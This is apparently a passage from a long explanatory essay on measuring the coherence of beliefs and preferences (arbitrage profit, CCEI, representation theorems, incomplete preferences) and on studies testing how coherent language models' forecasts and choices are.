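Not everyone accepts that less incoherence is better in general. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that the amount a bettor could extract is not itself a good measure of how well probabilities guide action. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that learning some facts can make an agent less coherent. For instance, a forecaster might give a probability of 0.1 to a strike, and 0.06 each to "strike and rain" and "strike and no rain". The last two should sum to 0.1 but sum to 0.12, so the arbitrage profit is 0.02/3, or about 0.007. If the union then calls a strike, Bayes' rule divides both 0.06s by 0.1, which gives 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, and the arbitrage profit rises fifteenfold to 0.1. If the union had instead called the strike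 off, the forecaster could have ended up perfectly coherent.

### What a CCEI of 0.95 guarantees

For purchases, Polisson and Quah build on Afriat's 1973 work to explain an intermediate CCEI in terms of cost. If the CCEI is 0.95, then for any percentage above 5, there is a continuous, strictly increasing utility function under which the consumer could never have saved more than that percentage on a purchase without being worse off. But under every such function, the consumer could have saved 5%, or as close to 5% as we like, on at least one purchase and been equally well off.

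The consumer who bought (4, 2) at prices of 2 and 1, then (2, 4) at prices of 1 and 2, has a CCEI of 0.8. One utility function that achieves this score is the smaller of 2a + b − 8 and a + 2b − 8. It gives both bundles a utility of 0, so on each trip the consumer spent $10 when the cheapest bundle that was at least as good cost $8.

In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique objects to calling a CCEI of 0.8 a 20% waste of income, because waste requires a standard of welfare and no utility function fits the choices. If waste just means that the consumer could have bought the same bundles for less, the amount wasted can differ from 1 − CCEI. In one of his examples, a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 spends $1 on each of two trips. Buying each bundle at the other trip's prices would have cost $1.30 in total, a saving of 35%.

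Echenique also objects to treating the CCEI as a measure of closeness to rationality. In his example, two consumers each switch between two sets of tastes. With one set, they spend 10% of their budget on coffee and 90% on milk, and with the other they do the reverse. The first consumer departs from their usual tastes on one trip in ten, while the second switches on every trip. At the prices Echenique chooses, both have a CCEI of 0.8, because the index depends on the worst cycle and not on how many purchases conflict. The Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of purchases that satisfy GARP together, is 0.9 for the first consumer and 0.5 for the second.

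The CCEI can even rise as tastes move further apart. In one example, a consumer buys only the first two of four goods on one trip and only the last two on the next. On each trip, the two goods bought cost $2 and $3, and the other two cost $1 each. If the consumer splits each budget equally between the two goods, the CCEI is 5/12, or about 0.42. If almost all of each budget goes on the $2 good, the CCEI is close to 0.5, although the squared distance between the two trips' budget shares has nearly doubled.

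Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting the index, and Echenique recommends their wording about cost. The disagreement is over using the number to rank agents. Training that raises a model's CCEI from 0.8 to 0.95 tightens the bound on its most costly inconsistency, but doesn't show that its preferences have become more stable. The index also has no natural pass mark. Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", since the number is familiar from statistical tests.

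### Could the questions have caught anyone?

Adding an event never lowers the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new event. Likewise, adding a purchase never raises the CCEI, because all the old cycles remain. A good score may therefore get worse as the batch grows, and some batches are too small or too badly designed to produce a bad score.

Power is the chance that a test would detect an agent who doesn't fit the theory. Calculating it requires an assumption about how that agent behaves. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) uses random choice. Suppose a consumer has $10 to spend on each of two trips and picks a random point on each budget line. Coffee and milk cost $2 and $1 on the first trip, and $1 and $2 on the second. GARP fails only if each purchase was affordable on the other trip. For the first purchase, this requires at least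 3⅓ of a possible 5 units of coffee, which has a 1/3 chance. The same holds for milk on the second trip, so the power is 1/9.

Five trips at each set of prices would raise the power to about 75%. But if the consumer had $25 on the second of the two trips, the power would be zero, because no purchase on that trip would have been affordable on the first. Tolerating small violations also lowers the power. With two trips and $10 each time, 96% of random consumers have a CCEI of at least 0.8. Aizcorbe's *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests* (1991) gives simple formulas for the least power a set of budgets can have against random behaviour, so a designer can rule out some weak designs without a simulation.

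The same calculation works for stated probabilities. If a model gives random probabilities to n candidates for one seat, and someone else might win, the answers are coherent with probability 1/n!, which is ½ for two candidates and 1/24 for four. If the model must also give the probability that none of them wins, the answers have to sum to exactly 1, and random answers almost surely fail.

High power against random choice doesn't guarantee high power against other agents. Echenique describes a consumer who spends 98% of the budget on milk on one trip and 98% on tea on the next. On the first trip, coffee and milk cost $1 each and tea costs 10 cents. If milk is the cheap good on the second trip, the CCEI is about 0.2. If coffee is the cheap good instead, the consumer satisfies GARP. Random consumers violate GARP equally often in both cases, because swapping the names of coffee and milk turns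 one design into the other. A designer worried about a particular fault should therefore simulate an agent that has it.

Results in one setting may not carry over to another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared consistency scores from two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 supermarket customers with scores from 22 investment choices the same people made in an experiment. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated. Another 302 customers made choices about risk, sharing money and food in an experiment, and their scores for the three kinds of choice were moderately correlated.

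### When random questions test nothing

A common test design, which draws prizes at random, has no power against any agent, because Lim and Strzalecki proved that any answers to such questions almost surely fit expected utility. If the prizes come from a continuous distribution, this holds for any number of questions, since no prize appears twice. We can give every prize in the chosen lottery a utility of 1 and every prize in the rejected lottery a utility of 0. These assignments never conflict, because each question has new prizes.

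The resulting utility function may value $13.27 above $13.40, and requiring utility to increase with money makes some violations possible. Lim and Strzalecki checked this on choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, whose questions follow this random design. They kept simple lotteries with known odds, and only those questions that a person had answered the same way all five times. This left 2,183 people with at least two questions each:

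| Requirement | People whose questions allowed a violation | People who violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility, with utility increasing in money | 1,024 | 92 |
| Expected utility, with utility increasing and concave | 2,008 | 616 |

No possible answers to these questions would have violated expected utility, even though rounded prizes can repeat and the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to real data. "None of the 2,183 people violated expected utility" is therefore true but gives no evidence about them. The table also shows why an evaluator should count only agents who could have failed. The 92 violators are 9% of the people whose questions allowed a violation, but only 4% of the whole sample.

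Random prices, by contrast, help in the lemma that Andrews uses to rule out ties. They remove exact ties, but every shopping trip still offers the same goods, so budget lines can cross and choices can conflict. If each question instead uses new prizes, the questions have nothing in common. A designer should therefore keep the goods or prizes fixed and randomize the prices or probabilities.

Reusing the same prizes across questions makes a lottery test much harder to pass by chance. Suppose the designer fixes three prizes and draws only the probabilities at random. Adding a constant to every utility changes no choices, so we can set one prize's utility to 0 and plot the other two as a point in a plane. Each question corresponds to a line through the origin that separates the utilities favouring one lottery from those favouring the other. Ten questions divide the plane into 20 sectors, so only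 20 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers fit expected utility, and someone answering at random would pass about 2% of the time. With new prizes in every question, all 1,024 sets would fit.

### Searching for harder questions

A more realistic agent can be much harder to detect. Lim and Strzalecki built 749,700 pairs of questions from five fixed prizes and simulated agents who distort probabilities, using three sets of parameters from earlier work. Depending on the parameters, the agents' answers to between 293 and 834 pairs violated expected utility with increasing utility, which is at most about one pair in 900. A random batch of 100 of these questions contains 4,950 pairs, so it would include between about two and six such pairs on average.

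A designer can deliberately search for such pairs. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan developed an adversarial method that searches for lotteries on which even the best-fitting expected utility model predicts a simulated agent's choices badly. Andrews's suggestion of using a second model to propose problems applies the same idea to the model under evaluation. But to find violations of expected utility itself, the search must be able to reuse prizes. If every question used new prizes, even a perfect search could find only violations of added requirements, such as that utility increase with money.

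Passing a long adversarial search is stronger evidence of coherence than passing a random batch, provided the search can find faults in agents known to have them. Failing shows that the model has an inconsistency, but the failure rate on adversarially chosen questions doesn't show how often the model is inconsistent on ordinary ones. To compare two models, an evaluator should give both the same questions or search equally hard for the faults of each. If a model's answers vary between runs, a search through thousands of questions will also find contradictions that arose by chance. Repeating each selected question several times helps to separate these from stable faults.

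## What does a rationalizing objective tell us about the agent?

If a model passes even a long adversarial search, we can conclude only that some objective fits its answers. The reverse direction of the theorem doesn't prove that the model holds the beliefs the objective describes, or that nobody can exploit it.

### Many objectives fit the same choices

A finite record of choices usually fits many objectives that disagree about other choices. For example, the two purchases of coffee and milk that illustrated Afriat's theorem fit both ab and the smaller of 2a + b − 8 and a + 2b − 8. The function ab ranks (2, 4) above (1, 7), giving them values of 8 and 7. The other function ranks (1, 7) higher, giving it a value of 1 and (2, 4) a value of 0.

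An evaluator can be more confident about features that all the rationalizing objectives share. For instance, every SEU objective with concave utility that fits the first purchase of weather tickets assigns rain at least twice the probability of dry weather. Andrews suggests that once a model passes the tests, researchers could examine the whole set of probability measures and utility functions that fit its choices.

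Savage's theorem derives a probability measure and a utility function from preferences over all acts. As Karni (2008) points out in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the probability measure is unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Under this assumption, the utility function can vary only in its unit and zero point. Savage's axioms don't imply the assumption, and no choice between acts can test it.

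To construct a different objective, we multiply each state's probability by some positive number, divide the utility of everything in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose an agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, and its utility for x dollars is u(x) in either. With multipliers of 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather, the new probabilities already sum to 1:

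| Objective | State | Probability | Utility of x dollars | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | Rain | 0.5 | u(x) | 0.5u(x) |
| Even odds | Dry | 0.5 | u(x) | 0.5u(x) |
| Rain likely | Rain | 0.8 | 0.625u(x) | 0.5u(x) |
| Rain likely | Dry | 0.2 | 2.5u(x) | 0.5u(x) |

The last column is the same for both objectives, so they give every act the same expected utility and lead to the same choice from any menu. The agent may think rain is as likely as not, or it may expect rain and have more use for money in dry weather.

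The two objectives can still lead to different choices after the agent learns something. Suppose a forecaster the agent trusts completely announces a 20% chance of rain. Under the even-odds objective, a given amount of u in dry weather now counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as much as in rain. Under the other objective, it counts (0.8 × 2.5)/(0.2 × 0.625) = 16 times as much. Karni describes a similar problem in insurance. An insurer may represent a client's current preferences correctly but with the wrong probabilities. When new information arrives, the insurer may offer a policy that the client will accept but that gives the client the wrong incentives.

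Karni solves this by observing more kinds of choices. In this framework, people also choose actions that affect what happens, such as a diet that lowers the risk of a heart attack, and they plan what to do after each possible test result. Under Karni's axioms, these choices reveal which bets leave someone equally well off whatever happens, and so determine a unique probability measure. Someone who writes synthetic problems can more simply state the odds, but this works only if the model uses those odds when it chooses.

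### Is it what the agent believes and wants?

Even if utility is the same in every state, the probability measure is unique only among objectives that use the same decision rule. With another rule, different numbers can produce the same preferences. Elliott (2017) emphasizes in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that uniqueness results always depend on a choice of rule and on assumptions about the functions that go into it.

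Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* gives a well-known example. In one version, we replace each probability p with c = 9p + 1, so an impossible event gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. Instead of adding up p × u over the events, where u is utility, the agent adds up c × u − u. Since c − 1 = 9p, the total is nine times the expected utility, and the agent makes the same choices. But c is not a probability measure, even if we multiply it by a constant, because it isn't additive. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, each gets 5.5, which sums to 11, while "rain or dry" gets 10.

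Zynda's numbers may be a rival account of the agent's beliefs or the same beliefs in other units, like a temperature in Fahrenheit. Alan Hájek treats them as a rival and asks why the probabilities should have priority. Edward Elliott replies in a later draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, that they are a rival only if exactly one set of numbers can correctly describe someone's beliefs, which few decision theorists would say about utilities. Elliott counts Zynda's numbers as a change of notation. The same goes for 10ᵖ, under which the numbers for incompatible events multiply instead of adding. But on Elliott's view, changing the probability of rain from 50% to 80% does change what we are saying about the agent's beliefs, even if we adjust the utilities so that every choice stays the same, so choices alone don't settle what the agent believes.

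Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that we cannot learn from the theorems what beliefs and desires are. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, even though it isn't one. In another example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. If his preferences somehow stay the same, the theorem still yields the same probabilities and utilities, which no longer describe what he believes and desires.

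To rule out such cases, we need an extra assumption that connects the objective to the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg present a dilemma about what kind of assumption this is:

- **It may be a factual claim about people.** Then the evidence counts against it, because people often fail to maximize expected utility. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not to save $10 on a computer that costs $2,295. We could limit the claim to people who satisfy the axioms perfectly, but then there is no evidence for it, because nobody has studied such people.
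- **It may be a definition of "belief" and "utility".** Then most people have neither, since they violate the axioms. Anyone who has them maximizes expected utility automatically, so the advice to maximize expected utility becomes pointless.

They find the same gap in a common argument for expected utility theory. The argument is that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, the theorem represents such preferences by an expected utility, and therefore we should maximize expected utility. Suppose drinking a glass of fine whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, but Jones pours it down the sink. If Jones's preferences match those of a puritan who maximizes expected utility, they satisfy the axioms, and the argument gives no reason to criticize Jones.

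David Christensen tried to close the gap by adding a norm that someone who is more confident of B than of A should prefer a prize that depends on B to one that depends on A. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this constrains only the order of someone's degrees of belief. For example, the formula 1/(1 − p) − 2 turns probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 into −1, 0 and 8, which keeps their order and so satisfies the norm, but the new numbers break the laws of probability.

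Zynda responds that only the order is real. The requirement to have probabilistic beliefs then reduces to de Finetti's axioms for "at least as likely as". The earlier ranking of groups of candidates satisfies these axioms, even though no probability measure agrees with it. Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda's view discards too much. If someone is offered a prize either if 2 + 2 = 4 or if George W. Bush is an alien, they can choose immediately. Choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien takes a little thought. A natural explanation is that the gap in confidence is much larger in the first case, but an order contains no information about the size of gaps.

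A more cautious conclusion is that people should act as if they maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg object that this only repeats the premise that people's preferences should satisfy the axioms. This is a good objection to using the theorem as a foundation for decision theory, but a weaker one to Andrews's proposal, because a designer who wants only coherent behaviour can use the theorem to check that no condition is missing. The objection matters when someone treats the resulting probabilities as the model's beliefs.

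Some philosophers think that having a belief is largely a matter of having the right pattern of preferences, which would narrow the gap. Elliott is sympathetic to this view but doubts that theorems like Savage's are enough to support it. These theorems assign probabilities only to events made up of states, so they leave out any beliefs the agent has about which act it will choose and what will result.

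### Starting from probabilities and utilities

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) treats probabilities and utilities as given instead of deriving them from preferences. The theory starts with cases where one act is clearly better than another, then extends these preferences to other acts by identifying when a rational agent should be indifferent. If someone should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, they should prefer A to C.

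For example, suppose act A gives a utility of 10 on heads and 4 on tails, while act C gives 3 on heads and 9 on tails. Neither act is better on both outcomes. But if the coin is fair, an agent would naturally be indifferent between C and an act B that swaps C's payoffs, giving 9 on heads and 3 on tails. A is better than B on both outcomes, so the agent should prefer A to C. Comparing their expected utilities, 7 and 6, gives the same answer, but we didn't have to assume that expected utility was the right standard.

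With enough such steps, Easwaran recovers all the preferences of expected utility theory, along with some for cases where expected utility is infinite or undefined. The assumptions are about as strong as the standard theory's. The approach explains why someone with given beliefs and desires should have certain preferences, which Jones's case showed to be missing. But it can't replace the reverse direction in a penalty, because it requires the agent's probabilities and utilities in advance.

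### Coherence leaves values open

Andrews calls coherence "in important respects value-neutral" and warns that a model can satisfy every axiom of SEU with a probability measure and a utility function that "could be terrible". Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent always spends 90% of its budget on flowers for the lobby and 10% on antibiotics. Every record with constant spending shares fits some utility function, so the agent's CCEI is 1 at any prices. An agent that usually buys what the patients need but sometimes contradicts itself has a lower score.

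### When every behaviour fits

If the class of objectives is wide enough, the axioms rule out no behaviour. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the original apple. A utility function that depends on time can rationalize this apparent cycle, because the agent may value a banana more than an apple at noon, a carrot more than a banana at one o'clock, and an apple more than a carrot at two. More generally, any behaviour maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to every other history.

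For this class, all data are rationalizable, so a correct penalty is zero everywhere. A representation theorem still holds, but it has no axioms. The useful theorems avoid this by restricting the class. Afriat's utility function depends on the bundle, not the trip, and SEU applies the same utility function to every purchase.

The designer imposes similar restrictions when deciding which questions are about the same thing. Andrews counts it as a violation if a model answers differently when the same problem is reworded. But he would assign the model one role for each batch, such as weather forecaster, and not require answers from different roles to agree. If every change of wording counted as a new situation, a model could contradict itself freely and receive no penalty.

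*A simple toy coherence theorem*, a 2024 post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, considers an agent that acts over many steps and restricts its objectives to those that value only the final state. Each action leads to a definite next state. If the agent can reach either coffee or tea from each of two rooms, and it goes for coffee from one and tea from the other, its behaviour fits only objectives that value the two drinks equally. This restriction isn't always enough, because if every route leads to a different final state, any route is optimal under an objective that values its final state most.

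Some writers infer from coherence that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed, meaning that they consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah disputes this inference, while *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a version of it. A system that fits a utility function over entire histories could do anything, so to predict its behaviour we would need to know more about the function, such as whether it concerns only a few outcomes or is simple in some other way.

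### Does incoherence cost the agent anything?

For stated probabilities, failing to fit an objective and being open to exploitation are the same thing, because de Finetti's axiom is the absence of a sure loss. This isn't true of representation theorems in general. The agent that needs taxi money when it rains violates SARSEU, but it ranks portfolios consistently, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of losing trades.

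Elliott Thornley set off a long dispute about this in 2023 with a post called *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley's target was a claim that AI safety researchers had often made: that known theorems show that any agent whose behaviour doesn't fit expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. The post goes through the theorems that people cite:

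| Theorem | Why it doesn't establish the claim |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern; Savage | They connect axioms to expected utility, without any result about dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | They constrain degrees of belief, but not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | It does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Completeness is the most important missing condition, because no single expected utility function can represent incomplete preferences. Thornley gives the example of someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning they don't consider either option at least as good as the other.

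A trader could try to exploit this gap by first offering the egg's owner the album in exchange for the egg, then offering the egg back for the album plus a dollar. The owner may accept both offers, since neither goes against any preference, and end up with the same egg and a dollar less.

But the owner doesn't have to accept both. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one you turned down earlier. Under this policy, the owner gives up the egg for the album, then keeps the album when the second offer comes. Refusing the second offer doesn't go against any preference either, because the owner never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows all the trades in advance and can plan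 for them.

Johan Gustafsson constructed a money pump that does force the loss. It assumes that how rational a choice is depends only on what can still happen, not on options the agent has already given up. Thornley replies that an advanced AI system might follow the policy anyway, so we can't safely use this principle to predict its behaviour. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

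The policy does require memory. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to choose between the egg and the album in one conversation, and between the album and the egg plus a dollar in another. A model with a preferential gap might choose the egg in the first and the album in the second. If we read each choice as a preference, the model ranks the egg above the egg plus a dollar, which counts as a violation in a test that treats more money as better. If the evaluator hands over both prizes, the model is also a dollar worse off than if it had made the opposite choices. A model that knew about both questions could have avoided this loss and kept the gap. Penalizing the separate answers would instead push it to put a dollar value on the difference between the egg and the album.

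### What the critics replied

Some commenters on Thornley's post objected to its title. One argued that the theorems are real and clearly relevant to coherence, and that nobody would deny the existence of Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting just because its assumptions can fail. They also found completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another commenter preferred to call any result a coherence theorem if it shows that agents who follow certain principles have a certain property. Thornley replied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would count under that definition but still wouldn't show that agents who don't fit expected utility theory pursue dominated strategies.

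Some critics also said that hardly anyone had claimed that every advanced AI system would fit expected utility exactly, since a system could violate an axiom in a case that never comes up. Thornley answered that the post disputes the weaker claim that for every agent that doesn't fit expected utility, there is at least one situation in which it will pursue a dominated strategy. None of the theorems on the list proves even this weaker claim, and calling them coherence theorems makes that easy to miss, though the critics were right that much of the disagreement is about a name.

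### Objectives for incomplete preferences

An agent with preferential gaps can still be represented mathematically, though not by a single utility function. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) drops completeness, which Robert Aumann considered "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, and represents preferences by a family of utility functions. In a simple version, the agent prefers one option to another if every function in the family ranks it higher. If one function values the egg at 10 and the album at 5, and another does the reverse, the agent has no preference between them. If adding a dollar to the egg raises its value by 1 in both functions, the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but still has no preference between the egg with the dollar and the album.

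*Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (Pedersen and Alexander, 2025) shows that any incomplete preferences that meet a coherence requirement similar to de Finetti's can be extended to complete ones. A utility function can represent the complete preferences, but its values may have to include infinitely small numbers. The result therefore covers agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent always puts saving a life ahead of money. It would give up a dollar for any chance of saving a life, however small. Utilities that are ordinary numbers can't represent these preferences, but utilities that make a dollar worth an infinitely small fraction of a life can.

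The extension also shows how an objective can contain more than the agent's preferences. A completed ranking must rank the egg against the album, even if the agent has no view about how they compare.

### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales asks whether developers would end up with systems that nobody can exploit. He first notes that no true money pump exists for continuity. Someone who violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This is not a guaranteed loss, though it may seem excessive.

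Bales also doubts that competition will remove every exploitable preference. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet their companies survive in highly competitive markets. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to take advantage of it and can offer the right trades. Fraud and threats work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation that a system could use for something else, such as learning about financial markets. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation may bring advanced systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they often face, but probably not all the way.

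## How coherent are language models by these tests?

The most complete measurements so far are of stated probabilities. In September 2026 Andrews and Sarkar published the arbitrage profits a bettor could make against 15 language models. These profits measure every kind of incoherence among the probabilities the models gave to the events tested. Most tests of preferences have checked only selected properties.

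### Forecasts of stock returns

Each question concerned a stock's return on the next trading day. The prompt listed the previous 60 daily returns in units of their standard deviation, but not the name of the stock. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. Four ranges give 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain: four single ranges, six pairs and four groups of three. The model answered each question in a separate session, without seeing its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

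The mean arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. The profit for GPT-OSS-120B was usually small but reached at least 0.01 in 6 of the 100 cases. Mistral's result means that, on average, any coherent set of forecasts would differ from the model's by about 20 percentage points on at least one event.

Accuracy varied much less, with mean Brier scores per event between 0.1966 and 0.2157. One reason is that the Brier score squares errors. If forecasts allow an arbitrage profit of 0.1994, replacing them with the nearest coherent forecasts is certain to lower the total score by at least 0.1994², or about 0.04, but this is only 0.003 per event. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The actual returns may have been in some models' training data, which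 would improve their accuracy but not make them incoherent, because a model that had memorized every outcome could answer with coherent 0s and 1s.

The sample includes Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, but not the models released since. Of the 365,100 answers, 345,500 came from GPT-OSS-120B, an older model and the only one on which Andrews and Sarkar tried different ways of asking.

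### Where does the incoherence come from?

Questions that linked two stocks or several days raised the arbitrage profit. Adding 16 questions about the joint behaviour of two stocks raised it by 0.0024 on average. Extra events can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. A linked set included every event needed to split one probability into parts, such as the chance that stock A rises sharply and the chances that it does so while stock B is in each of the four ranges. A dispersed set spread its joint events over different ranges, so the parts never added up to a whole. The profit was higher for the linked sets, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

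Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, raising the profit up to about tenfold. The most damaging were an expression of optimism about the stock and the comment "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Even a mention of a phone battery at 70% had a statistically significant effect. The same remark accompanied all 14 questions, so the model wasn't responding to different information about different events.

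A slight pull towards 70% would be enough to cause an increase of this size. If a model moves each of its coherent answers 5% of the way to 0.7, the probabilities of the four ranges sum to 0.95 + 4 × 0.035 = 1.09. A bettor who sells the model a quarter of a $1 ticket on each range collects 27.25 cents and pays out 25 cents, for a sure profit of 2.25 cents per dollar of stake.

Useful information didn't always raise the profit. Listing how often past returns fell in each range lowered it, but telling the model to count them itself and then apply its judgement raised it sharply. Adding the company's name and a recent headline also raised the profit.

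Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly removed the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce, so GPT-OSS-120B can give coherent forecasts for these events. When it sees all the questions together, it only has to choose four probabilities that sum to 1 and add combinations of them to get the other ten. The incoherence seems to arise because the model works out each answer separately and doesn't start from the same four probabilities each time.

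Two other results support this explanation. Asking about an event and its complement together lowered the profit, while pairing events with a looser logical connection raised it, so the benefit doesn't come just from asking more questions at once. Also, 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, so random variation is not the main cause.

However, four ranges are easy to keep consistent. The result doesn't show that the model could reconcile forecasts for four days, which have 256 possible outcomes, or that it would give the same four probabilities in another session.

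### Tests of preferences

In 2023 the economists Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, sharing and food. They tested its choices against GARP, which is both necessary and sufficient for utility maximisation. Andrews reports that the average CCEI exceeded 0.997 in all four areas, higher than for people in comparable experiments.

Each decision involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets. Purchases can be consistent when compared two at a time but inconsistent over longer cycles only if there are at least three goods, so the design couldn't detect this kind of incoherence. A model could also earn a perfect score by following a simple habit, such as always spending half the budget on each good.

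Later studies have mostly had models choose between statements or lotteries. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) fitted utility functions to models' choices between outcomes, such as political events and personal gains. It reported that larger models had more coherent preferences, as measured by properties such as transitivity and consistency with expected utility. A perfect fit would show that a utility function exists, but an approximate fit leaves some choices unexplained.

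Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences extend to new cases. They took statements from the earlier work and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A set might run from a poor generator to an excellent one. They compared every version with the same 30 unrelated statements, asking about each pair 20 times and reversing the order of the options half the time. As the versions improve, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them over a given statement.

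When models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But only 59.5% of the sequences of seven choice rates never fell. Larger models in the GPT-5.4 family did not consistently do better, while reasoning before answering usually helped:

| Model | Sequences that never fell, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
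| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

One changed answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail this measure, although the best-fitting sequence that moved in only one direction accounted for 93% of the variation on average. But a sequence passes if the rate never changes. A model that always picked the first option would choose every version half the time and get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model. The results are good evidence that preferences are less orderly than the earlier work suggested, but a poor basis for ranking models.

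A model with a preferential gap between, say, a generator and a holiday could fail too, without having intransitive preferences.

*Sparks of Rationality* checks the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately and finds that models comply more often when they reason first. Its questions about continuity and independence include an instruction to maximize monetary gain. In one, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. A correct answer shows that the model can follow the instruction, but it is little evidence of how the model would answer Allais's questions without that instruction.

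*Sparks of Rationality* reports that most of the models nearly always preferred an urn with known odds to one with unknown odds. In the example it gives, only a red ball wins. Someone maximising subjective expected utility (SEU) would make the same choice if they expected few red balls in the unknown urn. To identify ambiguity aversion, the researchers would also need to offer a bet on black.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports six checks on 12 models, which had to choose between portfolios without reasoning first. The models saw each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, and all of them preferred higher returns and lower risk. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1, but they did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives. This check adds a clearly inferior third portfolio, which should not change the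 odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and a score of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Scores ranged from 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15, to 0.920.

Keeping the odds constant when an option is added is a stronger requirement than having a utility function. A model might choose the better of the two original portfolios over the other 99% of the time before the third one appears and 90% afterwards. Its odds would fall from 99:1 to 9:1, but its ranking would stay the same. So the low scores show that the strength of these preferences depends on which options are available, but a utility function could still fit their order.

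### Do the decisions match the stated probabilities?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested beliefs and decisions together. They gave models information about a patient and asked for the probability of a medical condition. In a separate session, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no diagnosis. They proved a representation theorem with two conditions:

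1. Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's decision gives no further information about who has the condition.
2. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that some fixed utility function makes more worthwhile when the condition is present.

Both conditions hold if and only if the data could come from an agent that believes the stated probabilities and approximately maximizes some expected utility. The theorem describes the whole distribution of cases, so a finite sample can only provide statistical evidence about that distribution.

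Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 20 of them. If the disease is more common among those 20 than among the other 80, the model must have used information in its decisions that its stated probability left out, so it fails the first condition.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two settings on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model setup and task failed the first condition. For Llama, using the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15%. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the reduction was about 5%. Only one combination clearly violated the second condition.

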